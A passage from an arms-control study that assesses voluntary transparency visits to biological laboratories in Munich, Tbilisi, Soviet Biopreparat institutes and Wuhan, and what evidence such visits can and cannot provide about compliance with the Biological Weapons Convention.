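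The team leader said she would not write "full compliance" in the report, because the group had not seen everything. She did think that letting visitors choose which laboratories to see showed some transparency. Nobody asked to enter the tissue culture area, but another participant thought the hosts would have found a way to let them in if they had.

Her caution was also right because an institute complies with the treaty only if all its work has a peaceful purpose, including work in files classified above "restricted" and work it pays others to do. The visitors could not have justified a statement about all of that work by touring ordinary rooms, however many they saw.

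The group went through its impressions under four headings:

The participants agreed that the declared area seemed consistent with what they had seen. They gave that area as about 1,400 square metres, whereas Germany had declared 1,325. The small difference suggests that they were judging by eye. They attributed the empty laboratories to the holiday season and to staff who started and finished early.

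The equipment and material all seemed to fit the declared purposes. Only a set of animal cages looked unused. The hosts explained that they had bought the cages years earlier for emergencies and normally contracted out all animal work. Such work is sensitive because researchers use animals to find out how dangerous an agent is, and the visit did not cover the places where contractors did it.

**Personnel.** The visitors approved of the staff training and of how the institute assessed people's character before letting them work at level 3. But they saw a potential conflict of interest in one senior scientist being a project leader and also responsible for both safety and security.

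The mainly Western team received most of the documents it had requested, including some on dual-use research of concern, meaning peaceful research that others could misuse to cause serious harm. The team had asked only for a blank form on this topic, but one member thought the hosts would probably have provided a completed one with the names removed. The team never received the safety incident report it had requested. Its members assumed that the hosts had forgotten it or run out of time, and thought they could have got it by insisting.

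None of the experts asked for a formal interview, requested a photograph or checked the coordinates. They told each other that they had learned enough from the briefings, and Lentzos writes that they felt such tools were out of place on a goodwill visit.

The visitors presented their summary to the whole group, including the hosts, and accepted a few minor changes. They wrote that everything they had seen was relevant to the institute's stated peaceful purposes, but that safety incident reporting "could have been made available". Their conclusion went further, citing "reassurance that all activities" were within the purposes that Article I permits.

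Passoth and Hoberg make even stronger claims in the hosts' later article. They write that participants confirmed that all the institute's facilities and tasks served exclusively peaceful purposes, and they state in a heading that the institute has "fully met" the treaty's demands. They do not mention the missing incident report. They write instead that the visitors received information on how the institute keeps records of incidents, but this information does not replace the records themselves.

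According to Espona, Iran had warned in 2013 that peer review might create "a false sense of assurance". The visitors to Munich were fairly careful about what they had established, and most of the exaggeration came afterwards. A diplomat who read only the hosts' article would think the experts had reached the conclusion their chair had refused to write.

### What the findings rested on

The visitors based some findings on things they had seen and others on documents or on what the staff told them:

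| Finding | Rooms, equipment and strains | Documents and talk |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's size matches its declaration | A walk through most of about 60 rooms, without measuring | The declared floor area |
| The equipment suits research and diagnosis | Laboratories seen by both teams; level 3 laboratory entered by two visitors | The hosts' explanations of unused cages and odd signs |
| Types and quantities of pathogens fit peaceful purposes | Freezers and refrigerators, some of them opened | Strain numbers from the briefing; an explanation of the strain database |
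| Access to dangerous material is under control | Guards, locks and an airlock | A description of the database and entry log |
| The staff are suitable and well trained | Four or five people at work on the first tour | Training records; statements about vetting and trust |
| The institute reviews risky research | None | Documents on procedure, including a blank form |
| The institute controls transfers and exports | None | Written procedures |
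| Publications fit the declared work | None | One participant's scan of the 36 listed publications |

The physical evidence was most useful for ruling out large-scale production. A state that wanted to produce anthrax by the kilogram would need large fermenters, drying equipment and storage, which are difficult to hide from a dozen specialists who are allowed to open any door. Nobody reported seeing such equipment or storage, so the visitors had good grounds to think that the institute was not producing weapons at the time of the visit.

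The visit showed much less about the microbes themselves. Lentzos describes no sampling or testing, so the visitors had to rely on labels and the hosts' word for what was in the vials. A strain altered to resist treatment would look the same in a freezer as any other.

The documents mostly showed that procedures existed. A blank review form shows which questions the institute asks about a risky project. Visitors also need completed forms, preferably including one for a project that the institute rejected or changed, to see how it answers those questions. The training records were better evidence because they recorded training that had taken place.

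### The server, the sequence data and the software

Nobody appears to have examined the institute's computers. In the diagnostics department, the host told Lentzos's team that the institute had its own server and network to protect patients' personal data. The conversation then moved on, and Lentzos does not report that anyone asked what else was on the server, who could log in or what programs ran there.

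The visitors also saw at least two rooms with sequencing machines, which read the genetic code of a sample and produce large data files. They could see that the machines suited a diagnostic laboratory, but not what the scientists had sequenced or how they used the files. Lentzos's account of the tour and the assessment does not mention the sequence data banks, which Germany had declared as part of its biodefence work.

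The hosts were open about this side of the institute. A photograph in Passoth and Hoberg's account shows the head of microbial genomics and bioinformatics explaining how the institute uses sequencing to develop tests and trace outbreaks. Guests can learn what a tool is for from such a demonstration, but they cannot see how the staff have used it.

The only software-related finding concerned the database that controlled access to the level 3 strains. After staff explained it in detail, the visitors judged the method suitable, though not state of the art. They were interested in the database as a way of restricting physical access to the strains. Lentzos does not mention anyone searching it or comparing its entries with the log of people entering the laboratory.

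The rules did little to encourage such checks. They covered rooms, equipment, paper documents and laboratory journals, but Lentzos mentions no provision for looking at files on a screen. The visitors had also handed in their own devices, so they could not have analysed a file even if given one. An organiser who wanted to use the Munich rules at a computational site would have to add provisions for examining files, which would be the main object of the visit.

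Quality audits could not fill the gap at the time. The institute's central diagnostics unit had been accredited as a medical laboratory since 2012, but the genomics and bioinformatics division first received this accreditation in 2022, according to the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology's *Quality Management* page. The outside assessors who examine laboratories for accreditation check whether they are competent and produce reliable results, not whether they do weapons work.

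In 2016, this omission probably did little harm to the verdict. The institute's most dangerous holdings were physical, and the visitors were right to spend their time on them. But a similar two-day visit to a group with the same sequence data and no physical holdings would have produced almost no findings.

### Can a visit convey intent?

Drawing on the Munich visit, Lentzos argues that biological arms control is about managing the risks of knowledge, so counting equipment and measuring quantities matter less than in other fields of arms control. A visit is valuable because experts can talk to one another and the host can explain the purpose of its research. She thought the institute's people, processes and know-how mattered more than its hardware.

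She had made a plan for such visits the year before. Lentzos (2015), in *3D BIO*, proposed a voluntary group of states with biodefence programmes and laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level. They would do three things, which explain the name:

1. **Declare.** Each state would reaffirm that it will not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use biological weapons.
2. **Document.** It would regularly report its relevant facilities and activities, its laws, and what it does to enforce them.
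3. **Demonstrate.** It would host regular visits from the other members, much as Richard Lennane had suggested. Scientists could also spend short periods in one another's laboratories.

Lentzos limited the group to these states because, like Lennane, she thought biodefence can easily turn unlawful, and because there would be few enough sites to visit at a reasonable cost. The members could begin without a new treaty or inspectorate, and their experience might later help states design a binding system. She acknowledged that American, British and Russian trial visits in the 1990s had failed to settle whether Russia was complying, largely because of problems with access.

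The Munich visit tested part of this plan. Germany had declared and documented its work, then let visitors in. But there was no return visit or fixed schedule, so nobody could check whether the institute looked the same a year later, or whether the 18 extra posts had turned into a new department.

The visit provided some evidence about Germany's intent. Germany had invited states it could not count as close allies and let their experts choose which rooms to see, and its staff answered questions freely. A government with a weapons programme in that building would have taken a considerable risk by doing the same, so the openness is evidence of innocence. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily a guilty host could have prepared. The institute had at least two months between the invitation and the visit, and it kept the right to refuse any request.

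However, conveying intent does not establish it. If two scientists at the institute had been trying to make anthrax resistant to antibiotics for use in a weapon, they would have used the same cabinets, freezers and sequencers that the visitors saw. A colleague could have led the tour without knowing about their work. The evidence would have been in their laboratory journals, project reviews, messages and reports to the defence ministry. The visitors saw an example journal chosen by the host and a blank review form.

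The visitors could have made better use of the existing rules by interviewing several junior scientists separately about the same project, then comparing their answers with the project's data sheet and journal. A false story is harder to keep up across several people and records than in one conversation with a director. Lentzos would put more emphasis on dialogue with staff and on documentation in future visits, but she considers formal interviews a poor fit. Her approach suits visits meant to help experts build trust and learn from one another, but it gives less evidence to a state that does not already trust the host.

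In an interview that Passoth and Hoberg published with their account, Zöller said that outsiders could in principle check whether such work is peaceful, but only if independent inspectors have unhindered access. His own institute's visit could not meet that standard. His example of such a check was finding out whether a facility makes agents in quantities large enough for offensive use, which is also the kind of question that the Munich visitors were best placed to answer.

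Lentzos also suggested a team meeting beforehand and more exchange between hosts and visitors, much as the Benelux reviewers had. Most of the visitors in Munich had never met before and largely worked as individuals. At a preparatory meeting, the team might have assigned someone to ask about the sequence data banks.

She concluded that the experts had judged the institute compliant "with a high degree of confidence". They had little reason to judge otherwise, since no participating state had accused the institute of anything. Georgia, which had sent a participant to Munich, soon expressed interest in hosting a visit to its own laboratory, which faced more hostility.

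## Georgia 2018: a visit to an accused laboratory

The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi is Georgia's main laboratory for identifying dangerous diseases. It is named after an American senator who started a programme to renovate laboratories in former Soviet states. The center grew out of an agreement between the American and Georgian defence ministries, opened in 2013 and now belongs to the Georgian government. In 2018, a US Army research unit with nine American military staff was a tenant there.

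Russia accused the United States of using the laboratory as a cover for biological weapons work. Georgia invited all states parties, including Russia, to visit the laboratory and see for themselves.

### The accusations

Russian media had carried stories about American weapons laboratories near Russia's borders for years. In *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger*, Lentzos (2018) traces how Russian officials began repeating them. In April 2018, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, questioned the "real goals" of these laboratories. Britain had just blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury.

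In early September, British police issued warrants for two Russian suspects. A week later Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, told reporters in Moscow that he had thousands of pages of secret documents. He said they pointed to illegal medical experiments on Georgians at the Lugar Center.

On 4 October, Major General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, endorsed Giorgadze's claim that 73 people had died. According to Civil.ge's *Russian military press bio-warfare claims, refuse to visit “suspect” Tbilisi facility*, he also said that the US Army was the laboratory's real patron and that Georgian staff could not see its documents. The chair of the Russian parliament's defence committee threatened "diplomatic and military measures". The Pentagon told DW that the accusations were invented.

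The numbers changed. At the United Nations on 30 October, a Russian diplomat said that about 10% of more than 9,000 volunteers had died in one experiment, which would mean about 900 deaths.

The BBC examined the documents that Giorgadze had released and broadcast its results on 12 November, two days before the visit. The documents were genuine, but they described a programme to treat hepatitis C with drugs that doctors use worldwide. Lentzos considers the accusations part of a disinformation campaign that grew as Russia came under scrutiny over chemical weapons. The timing is consistent with that view, but the BBC's check of the documents is better evidence against the accusations, because a government can have a bad motive for making a true complaint.

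### A refusal that came before the visit

Georgia had sent its invitation on 24 July, seven weeks before Giorgadze spoke, and reminded states parties of it in a memo on 27 September. Russia replied in a diplomatic note dated 10 October that the Pentagon had built the laboratory, that the United States still paid for its operation and security, and that Georgia had made it part of the health system to hide its true purpose. Russia called the invitation an attempt "to create an illusion of legitimacy and transparency".

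Espona's own footnote dates this note to 10 October, five weeks before the visitors arrived, yet she cites it as a result of the exercise and as criticism of its achievements. By 5 October, the Russian foreign ministry had already confirmed that it would not send experts to what it called "a propaganda seminar". The note is therefore not evidence that Russia studied the experts' findings and found them weak, because there were no findings yet.

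### Two days at the Lugar Center

Nineteen experts and diplomats from 17 states took part on 14 and 15 November, according to Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018). The states included Cameroon, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uganda and the United States. The three observers were from the European Union's diplomatic service, the treaty's Implementation Support Unit and King's College London, which Lentzos represented. Germany offered to pay for travel, so poorer states could attend.

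The rules closely followed those in Munich, including the hosts' right to refuse a request case by case. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) describes a very different atmosphere. More than a dozen journalists, including a Russian television crew, filmed the visitors as they got off the bus. Georgia's deputy foreign minister told the room that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda". The visitors asked no questions at this stage, and many of the officials could not ask any in front of the press.

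The hosts then gave a more technical briefing without the journalists, presenting figures for staff, budget and strains of dangerous microbes. In 2017, they had tested 1,030 soil samples, 1,365 rodent samples and about 1,000 others for especially dangerous pathogens, and only 18 had produced confirmed cultures. They also explained why the building had more high-containment space than they used, which a suspicious visitor would certainly have asked about. Some of the space had failed certification, and staff now did lower-risk work there.

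The visitors toured all the laboratories at biosafety level 2. On the second morning, four experts spent three hours in the level 3 laboratory, while the others went through the warehouses, the incinerator and the administrative building from roof to basement. Lentzos writes that all doors were open to the visitors.

The visitors also entered the US Army unit's laboratory and offices. Its staff presented projects on the causes of fever, antibiotic resistance, HIV, and local ticks and mosquitoes, and gave the visitors copies of the slides. The staff said the unit did no classified work and was free to publish its research.

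Lentzos saw visitors make at least half a dozen requests for documents. The team received records of biosafety committee meetings, which are better evidence than the blank review form in Munich because they show what a committee discussed. Some documents were in Georgian, which most of the visitors probably could not read.

Staff also showed the visitors electronic records and demonstrated the database that tracks the strains. This went beyond the written rules, which mentioned only paper documents and barred visitors from using the laboratory's computers. However, neither account describes anyone comparing the database with the vials in the freezers or asking to see the genomics laboratory's sequence files.

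The team wrote its report in private on the second afternoon, without the hosts. The leader, Kathryn Tham Bee Lin of Malaysia's defence ministry, had prepared a draft. The members agreed on the substance but spent nearly three hours on the wording because they knew the report would be used politically.

The visiting team found the laboratory's size, staff and pathogens consistent with what Georgia had told them, and "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". This statement is more careful than the Munich visitors' reassurance about "all activities" because it covers only what the team saw.

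### Russia's claims and the visitors' evidence

The visit tested some of Russia's claims much better than others:

| Russian claim | What the visitors learned | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The health laboratory is a cover for military work | The equipment and strains suited diagnosis and research | The World Health Organization had accredited three of its laboratories |
| The US Army does secret research there | They entered all the unit's rooms and heard about its projects | None that settles the matter |
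| The United States pays for its operation and security | They saw budget figures, but their report does not cover funding | Georgia says it has paid for everything since 2018 |
| Experiments killed at least 73 people | Their report does not mention the deaths | The BBC found an ordinary hepatitis C programme |

The visit did least to answer the most serious accusation, that patients had died in a drug trial years earlier. The BBC learned more about this claim from the documents than the experts did from the visit. Experts cannot find out whether patients died by touring laboratories. They would need patient files, the trial's ethical approval, death certificates and interviews with the doctors.

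The question of funding would have been easier to settle, because the visitors could have asked for the year's contracts and payments and added a sentence about them to their report.

### What Russia said afterwards

On 22 November, Zakharova dismissed the visit as an introductory tour. According to TASS's *Russia expects US, Georgia to clarify Lugar Center’s activities*, she complained that the favourable findings appeared only on the laboratory's website, in an unsigned statement that did not name the experts.

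Zakharova had a point, since Georgia did not submit the official papers until December, and even those named the visiting states but few of the people. However, Lentzos had already published an article about the visit under her own name. Zakharova also suggested that the visitors had not asked what research the US Army did there, but they had heard a presentation on it and questioned the Army unit's staff.

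Russia's foreign ministry continued to claim that Americans were conducting "illegal medical experiments" at the laboratory, as the Georgian outlet Agenda.ge reported in *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia*. The outlet apparently confused the visitors with experts from the World Health Organization.

According to Myth Detector, Russia complained in May 2020 that Georgia had not answered a June 2019 request for access. Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs offered to host another multinational team that included Russians, but refused a visit by Russia alone (*Comment by the MFA of Georgia*). According to 1TV's *Russian MFA*, Russia replied that a visit would make sense only if its experts could enter every laboratory, including any under American control, and see all the documents they requested.

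The 2018 visitors had already entered every laboratory, so the two governments argued mainly about who would go and whether the hosts could withhold documents.

Armenia, a Russian ally that also has American-funded laboratories, did let Russian specialists into them. JAMnews' *Biological laboratories created by Pentagon in Armenia* quotes the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, as saying he thought the specialists were convinced. But that is the host's impression, and the laboratories were still under discussion when Russia's foreign minister visited Armenia the following year.

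### Does the host's control make the assurance false?

Iran has warned since 2013 that peer review may create false assurance. Russia has questioned whether it increases transparency, and Cuba doubts that a "completely voluntary" process can assess how states carry out the treaty. The harshest criticism that Espona reports came from a state interviewed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. That state argued that the assurance from visits is largely an illusion because hosts fully control access to sites, people, activities and information.

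The hosts' control of the Tbilisi visit mattered more for some decisions than for others. Georgia chose the purpose, which was to demonstrate that the laboratory complied with the treaty. That partly explains why the visitors did not investigate the alleged deaths, so the critics are right on this point.

Their argument about the guests is weaker, because Georgia invited every state party, although it limited the team to about 20 people. The rules also required the team to record any disagreement in its report. A Russian expert could have asked to see particular rooms and files, then put any objections in writing for all states parties to read.

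The visitors also had good evidence about the rooms, because they went wherever they wanted. But Georgia had just over 16 weeks between the invitation and the visit. It could easily have removed a few vials in that time, though hiding a production plant would have been difficult.

The critics' case is strongest on documents. The visitors could ask only for papers they knew or guessed existed, and the staff could refuse. An undeclared project might have left its main traces in contracts, emails and laboratory journals that nobody thought to request. This would be a much bigger problem at a computational group, where nearly all the evidence is in files.

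The experts gained real evidence about the buildings and equipment and weaker evidence about past work, so calling the assurance an illusion is too strong.

Cuba's objection is harder to answer. A government with a weapons programme can decide not to invite anyone, and other states can infer little from that because most innocent governments have not invited anyone either. Even if every voluntary visit were thorough, other states would learn nothing about the countries that worried them most.

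Supporters largely concede this. Georgia, Germany and their co-sponsors wrote that visits are "no substitute for verification", but argued that they still provide some reassurance, help states improve how they carry out the treaty, and connect the debates in Geneva with everyday laboratory work. These claims are reasonable, and the Moroccan and Kyrgyz reviews support the one about improvement, but these benefits do not help a host convince a hostile government.

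Lentzos sees visits as a possible step towards formal assessments of compliance. As in Munich, though, she thought the rules were too much like those of an inspection, and would have dropped formal interviews, written questions and photographs. An accused laboratory needs those tools, because other governments can check a written answer against other evidence, which they cannot do with an informal conversation.

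### Do voluntary visits delay a binding protocol?

China argued in 2022 that voluntary measures should contribute to a legally binding verification protocol "rather than hinder" it. Venezuela has also criticised voluntary measures in the absence of a protocol, and other states worry that visits distract from negotiating one.

There is little sign that visits have caused the delay. States were already divided over a legally binding agreement long before Georgia invited 20 people to the laboratory. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, ten years before France proposed peer review. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, quotes the Czech diplomat who chaired the 2018 talks on strengthening the treaty. He saw "no prospect of consensus" on a legally binding agreement "now or in the near future".

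The concern is still reasonable, because a government that does not want a protocol can point to visits as proof that it is doing something. But negotiators who want inspections will need to know how long a tour takes and which requests cause trouble, and they can learn this from voluntary visits.

### Whom the visit could persuade

Three audiences had different evidence about the Lugar Center and different reasons to believe it.

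The visitors could rely on their own observations. Lentzos reports that they had no real disagreements and left more confident in Georgia's compliance. The group included Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, which makes their agreement more credible. Nine of the 17 visiting states, including Germany, then put their names to the official paper. The other eight governments did not publicly endorse the findings, though they may have had no doubts about them.

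Friendly states that did not send visitors had only an 11-paragraph report and Lentzos's longer account to go on, so they had to trust the visitors' judgement. Belgium evidently did, since it co-sponsored the paper without sending anyone. The visitors' range of nationalities made them easier to trust, because a team with a Malaysian leader and members from Iraq and Mali does not look like a group of Georgia's close allies. A state with no opinion about the laboratory could have learned a lot from the two papers.

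But most friendly states needed little persuading, and the visit mainly gave them something to cite. In the Global Partnership's *Declaration on Biological Security* (2022), 28 states and the European Union condemned Russian disinformation about such laboratories without mentioning the Tbilisi visit.

At the treaty's meeting in December 2018, the organisers presented the visit at a lunchtime event on transparency, convened by Germany and listed in BWPP's *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties* (2018). Russia and China were among the states that commented. According to Lentzos, the discussion covered divergent views on the purpose of visits and the risk that a weak method could lead to politically motivated conclusions. Georgia's foreign ministry later exaggerated the support it had won, claiming in 2020 that the experts' report had received "full approval and support" at the meeting.

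Russia had refused to take part and had called the event propaganda before it began. If Russian officials did not believe their own accusations, no finding would have made them stop. Officials who did believe them were unlikely to trust guests invited by Georgia, but they also gave up a chance to send their own expert.

Lentzos suggested designing future visits to make it politically possible for Russia to take part, or persuading Russia to host one. She noted that the World Health Organization inspects Russia's smallpox laboratory in Novosibirsk every two years, so Russia does accept outside inspectors under agreed rules.

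Russia could also have used the treaty's procedure for formal consultations. It did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and that June it sent Britain a note repeating its unanswered questions to Ukraine and the United States, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). A host in Georgia's position could ask its accuser for a similar list of questions before a visit and have the experts answer each one in their report. The accuser might still reject the answers, but other governments could judge whether it had good reason to do so.

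### Attempts to make visits a regular practice

Supporters have tried several times to gain formal recognition for visits. In 2016, 13 states proposed a sentence that would only have encouraged voluntary exercises, but the Review Conference left it out. Germany also proposed wording after the Munich visit on how peer review could improve national laws and confidence in compliance.

After the Tbilisi visit, Georgia, Germany and their co-sponsors supported two more practical ideas from the expert meetings of August 2018: a compendium of all the exercises and a voluntary fund to help states take part. That December, states parties could not agree on any results from those meetings, and their final report records the lack of consensus in a single line. Lentzos cites Richard Guthrie's account that Iran was responsible, to the visible frustration of China and Russia. The failure therefore had little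 to do with the dispute over the Lugar Center.

In 2022, France and 11 other states, among them Georgia, Germany and Morocco, included the compendium in their proposal for an exchange platform. They also wanted to use the platform's meetings to identify where states needed help.

Hosts could use a platform of this kind to learn from one another's mistakes, but they would still choose the purpose of a visit and which rooms and documents visitors see. Espona's suggested templates could reduce that control if states agreed in advance on what a host must show and on a geographically balanced group of observers.

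States also could not use a compendium to learn whether visiting experts would recognise a weapons programme, because all six exercises ended with favourable reports and nobody has shown that any of the hosts had such a programme. For that, states have to look at earlier visits to places that did have one.

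## Visits to Soviet institutes in 1991 and to Wuhan in 2021

In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes that belonged to a secret biological weapons programme. In February 2021, an international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) to study the origins of COVID-19 visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses.

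The Soviet visits come closest to testing whether visiting experts can recognise a weapons programme, because one of the hosts later defected and described what his side had hidden. The Wuhan visit took place outside the BWC, and the origin of the virus is still unresolved. The visit is relevant here because much of the evidence the visitors wanted was in files, and the hosts decided who could see them.

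### What the visitors to the Soviet Union already knew

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed its institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. According to Wright's (2001) obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he described a network of secret laboratories where several thousand people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

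Christopher Davis of British defence intelligence took part in the debriefing and later joined the visits. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalls learning that the Soviet Union was preparing weapons for use against whole populations and trying to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet foreign ministry in the spring of 1990. By October, the three governments had agreed to visit one another's sites.

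Two other participants have described what followed. Frank Malinoski, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute, gave his account in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*. Ken Alibek, then first deputy chief of Biopreparat, escorted the visitors to all four sites. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told the hosts' side in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

All three men were recalling events from years before, and they disagree on simple details, such as whether there were 12 visitors or 15. But Alibek and Davis, who had been on opposite sides, describe the most revealing incident in much the same way.

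### Four sites, chosen and cleaned by the hosts

Biopreparat controlled about 40 facilities. Alibek writes that the foreign ministry let Biopreparat choose which ones to open, and that it left out the Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk plants because their large fermenters would have revealed the programme. It offered the Leningrad institute, where Pasechnik had worked, because the visitors were bound to ask to see it and staff had already cleared it. The defence ministry refused to open any military site.

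The visitors had two days at each place:

| Institute | What the hosts said or did | What aroused suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Immunology, Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Lectured all morning, then served a long lunch | Guns on a guardroom wall |
| Applied Microbiology, Obolensk, near Moscow | Blamed hammers for the dents in a steel chamber | The chamber, and three floors for work on plague |
| Molecular Biology ("Vector"), Koltsovo, Siberia | Described all work on dangerous viruses as defensive | Huge fermenters, test chambers and signs of smallpox research |
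| Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, Leningrad | Said that a grinding machine was for salt | The machine |

The hosts wasted as much of the visitors' time as they could. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and directors stocked up on vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine. Alibek had ordered staff to disinfect those laboratories the weekend before, and he writes that the visitors could have safely walked through them in shirtsleeves.

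### Dents, fermenters and a mill for salt

At Obolensk, Davis pointed to a large building on a map and asked to go there. The visitors found a steel chamber in a dark room, and the hosts said the bulb was broken. When Davis tried to use a torch, one of the hosts grabbed it, and the two men struggled over it until others intervened. Davis saw by torchlight that the steel around the entrance was dented. A Soviet scientist said that workmen had used hammers to fit a badly made door.

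Davis believed explosions had caused the dents. Weapons developers set off charges in such chambers to test how well a blast spreads living microbes through the air. This chamber also had a tube where staff could expose animals' heads to the resulting mist.

Alibek confirms that the dents came from explosives. He adds that the scientist had forgotten the agreed story, which was to admit the explosions and call them defence research. That answer would have been much harder to refute, so the visitors got some of their best evidence because of his mistake.

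Malinoski was struck by the scale of the sites. He saw fermenters a storey and a half high and an empty two-storey cold room whose former contents nobody would explain. The US Army did its defensive research in two buildings at Fort Detrick, so he thought the Soviet institutes had far more capacity than defence required. The hosts replied that this was how they did things.

In Leningrad, the visitors stopped in front of a jet mill, a machine that grinds dry material into fine powder. Weapons makers need such powder because people can breathe it deep into their lungs. The deputy director said, "That's where we mill salt." Alibek had forgotten about the mill, which had been too heavy to move.

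At Vector, the visitors asked to take air samples and smears. Alibek said he would need permission and they would have to wait for an answer, so they dropped the request. He was relieved that they had not brought equipment to detect viral DNA, which he thought would have revealed smallpox.

Even a sample might not have revealed the weapons research at the institute in Leningrad. The Spectator (1993) reported that the institute used harmless vaccine strains in this research because it was in the middle of a city, so a visitor who took a swab might have found only a microbe with a legitimate medical use.

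### What people gave away

Malinoski met perhaps 10 to 30 people at a site with thousands of staff. They were guarded in formal meetings, but some boasted in the corridors, away from the tape recorders. He recalls the head of Obolensk saying that the visitors did not know how virulent plague could really be.

At Vector, scientists mentioned copying smallpox DNA, and Davis's group asked whether they had the virus itself. Under an agreement with WHO, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to keep it. Davis says the hosts denied having any, then held the group in a room for an hour or more while they made telephone calls. According to Malinoski, however, the hosts said they were working with smallpox. The two men may be remembering different conversations, but a written answer from the hosts would have been better evidence than either man's memory.

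Vector also had a computer model of how airborne particles travel over countryside and towns. Davis told Frontline that weapons planners need such a model, but that the hosts said it was for tracking pollution from chimneys. Neither he nor Malinoski describes anyone examining the model's inputs.

This model was the closest thing the visitors saw to the work of a computational group, and it was among the least conclusive clues. The same program can model soot from a power station or bacteria released over a city. The visitors would have needed the settings and results of past runs, which might have shown which of these the scientists had modelled.

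### Suspicion without proof

Malinoski believed the team had seen enough to say that the Soviet Union had an active weapons programme. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors were suspicious but could prove nothing. Malinoski's reasoning partly supports Biopreparat's view, because he told Frontline that the major proof was earlier intelligence and what Pasechnik had revealed.

The visitors to Munich in 2016 accepted their hosts' explanations for oddities such as the unused animal cages, but Davis and his colleagues rejected the explanations they heard, largely because a defector, Pasechnik, had told them what the Soviet institutes were for. Without his information, experts would still have wondered about the dents but would probably have left with unanswered questions.

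### The return visit and the agreement of 1992

A Soviet delegation of 13, including Alibek, visited four American sites in December 1991. At Fort Detrick, they asked to see a building that Soviet military intelligence had identified as a possible test chamber. They found a pile of greyish powder inside, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel put some on his finger, tasted it and agreed. The hosts in Leningrad had also given salt as an explanation, but the Americans' explanation was true and a visitor could check it on the spot.

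Alibek also noticed that the laboratory had two anthrax specialists, compared with about 2,000 in the Soviet programme, and concluded that it could not be producing weapons. But before the trip, the head of Biopreparat had told another delegate to bring back evidence that the Americans were making them.

An earlier visit, in 1972, had been no more persuasive. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities and called the visit superficial, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history published by the US National Defense University. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that American weapons work was continuing.

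Early in 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted to British leaders that the Soviet programme had continued. That September, the American, British and Russian governments issued a joint statement now known as the Trilateral Agreement, published in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping", though hosts could protect commercial secrets. The agreement also provided for comparable visits to American and British sites afterwards.

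These terms were much stronger than the rules in Munich or Tbilisi, but the governments promised only to set up working groups for military sites. This was a large gap, because Zilinskas, a scholar of the Soviet programme, lists three defence ministry institutes and a test island in the Aral Sea among the programme's major facilities.

By April 1994, American and British experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British parliament. Russian experts made return visits early that year. A working group then met in London in April and in Moscow in September to discuss rules for visits to military sites. A British minister told parliament in 1999 that these had been the group's only two meetings (Hansard, 1999).

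The visits lapsed mainly because the governments never agreed on access to military sites, and nothing in the statement obliged Russia to open them. The Western governments also held back. Malinoski thought the Gulf War had distracted them in 1991 and Soviet demands to inspect American sites had put them on the defensive. Davis recalls that they did not want to weaken Yeltsin.

David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits, called the agreement "a significant achievement" because it provided evidence of Soviet violations. In the same assessment, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, he wrote that it "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for its programme. Both judgements are fair, because the visitors gathered evidence of a violation but had no way to make the host explain it.

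### Three and a half hours in Wuhan

The Wuhan visit arose from a May 2020 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, which asked WHO to help identify the animal source of the virus and how it reached people (WHO, 2021). The visitors therefore had no mandate to judge compliance with the BWC or to inspect a laboratory.

China and WHO negotiated the terms for months. *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (China Daily, 2021) lists 16 meetings in July and August 2020, as well as a video conference between WHO experts and the Wuhan institute's coronavirus team. The institute therefore had about six months' notice of the kinds of questions visitors might ask.

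The joint study ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, and the international experts spent the first two weeks in quarantine. On 3 February, 13 of them spent three and a half hours at the institute, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO China Team Visits Lab at Centre of Conspiracies*.

The annexes to the joint report (WHO, 2021) describe the visit. The laboratory director, Yuan Zhiming, showed the team the highest-containment laboratory. The institute's director, Wang Yanyi, introduced its work and asked the visitors to support its application to become a WHO reference laboratory. Shi Zhengli, who led the bat coronavirus research, gave a long scientific talk. Five other professors attended, but the annex lists no technicians or students.

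The hosts made several statements that bear on a possible laboratory accident:

- Shi's team had collected about 19,000 samples and found coronaviruses in about 13% of them.
- The institute had grown three SARS-like viruses, none of them closely related to the virus that causes COVID-19.
- All staff had tested negative for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus.
- Outside auditors examined the institute every year and had found no problems.

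The visitors could have checked each of these against records such as laboratory notebooks, test results and audit reports, but the annex does not describe them examining any. Test records would also have settled a small ambiguity, which may be only a slip. The note-takers wrote in one place that the institute stored staff blood serum once a year, and in another that it tested serum twice a year.

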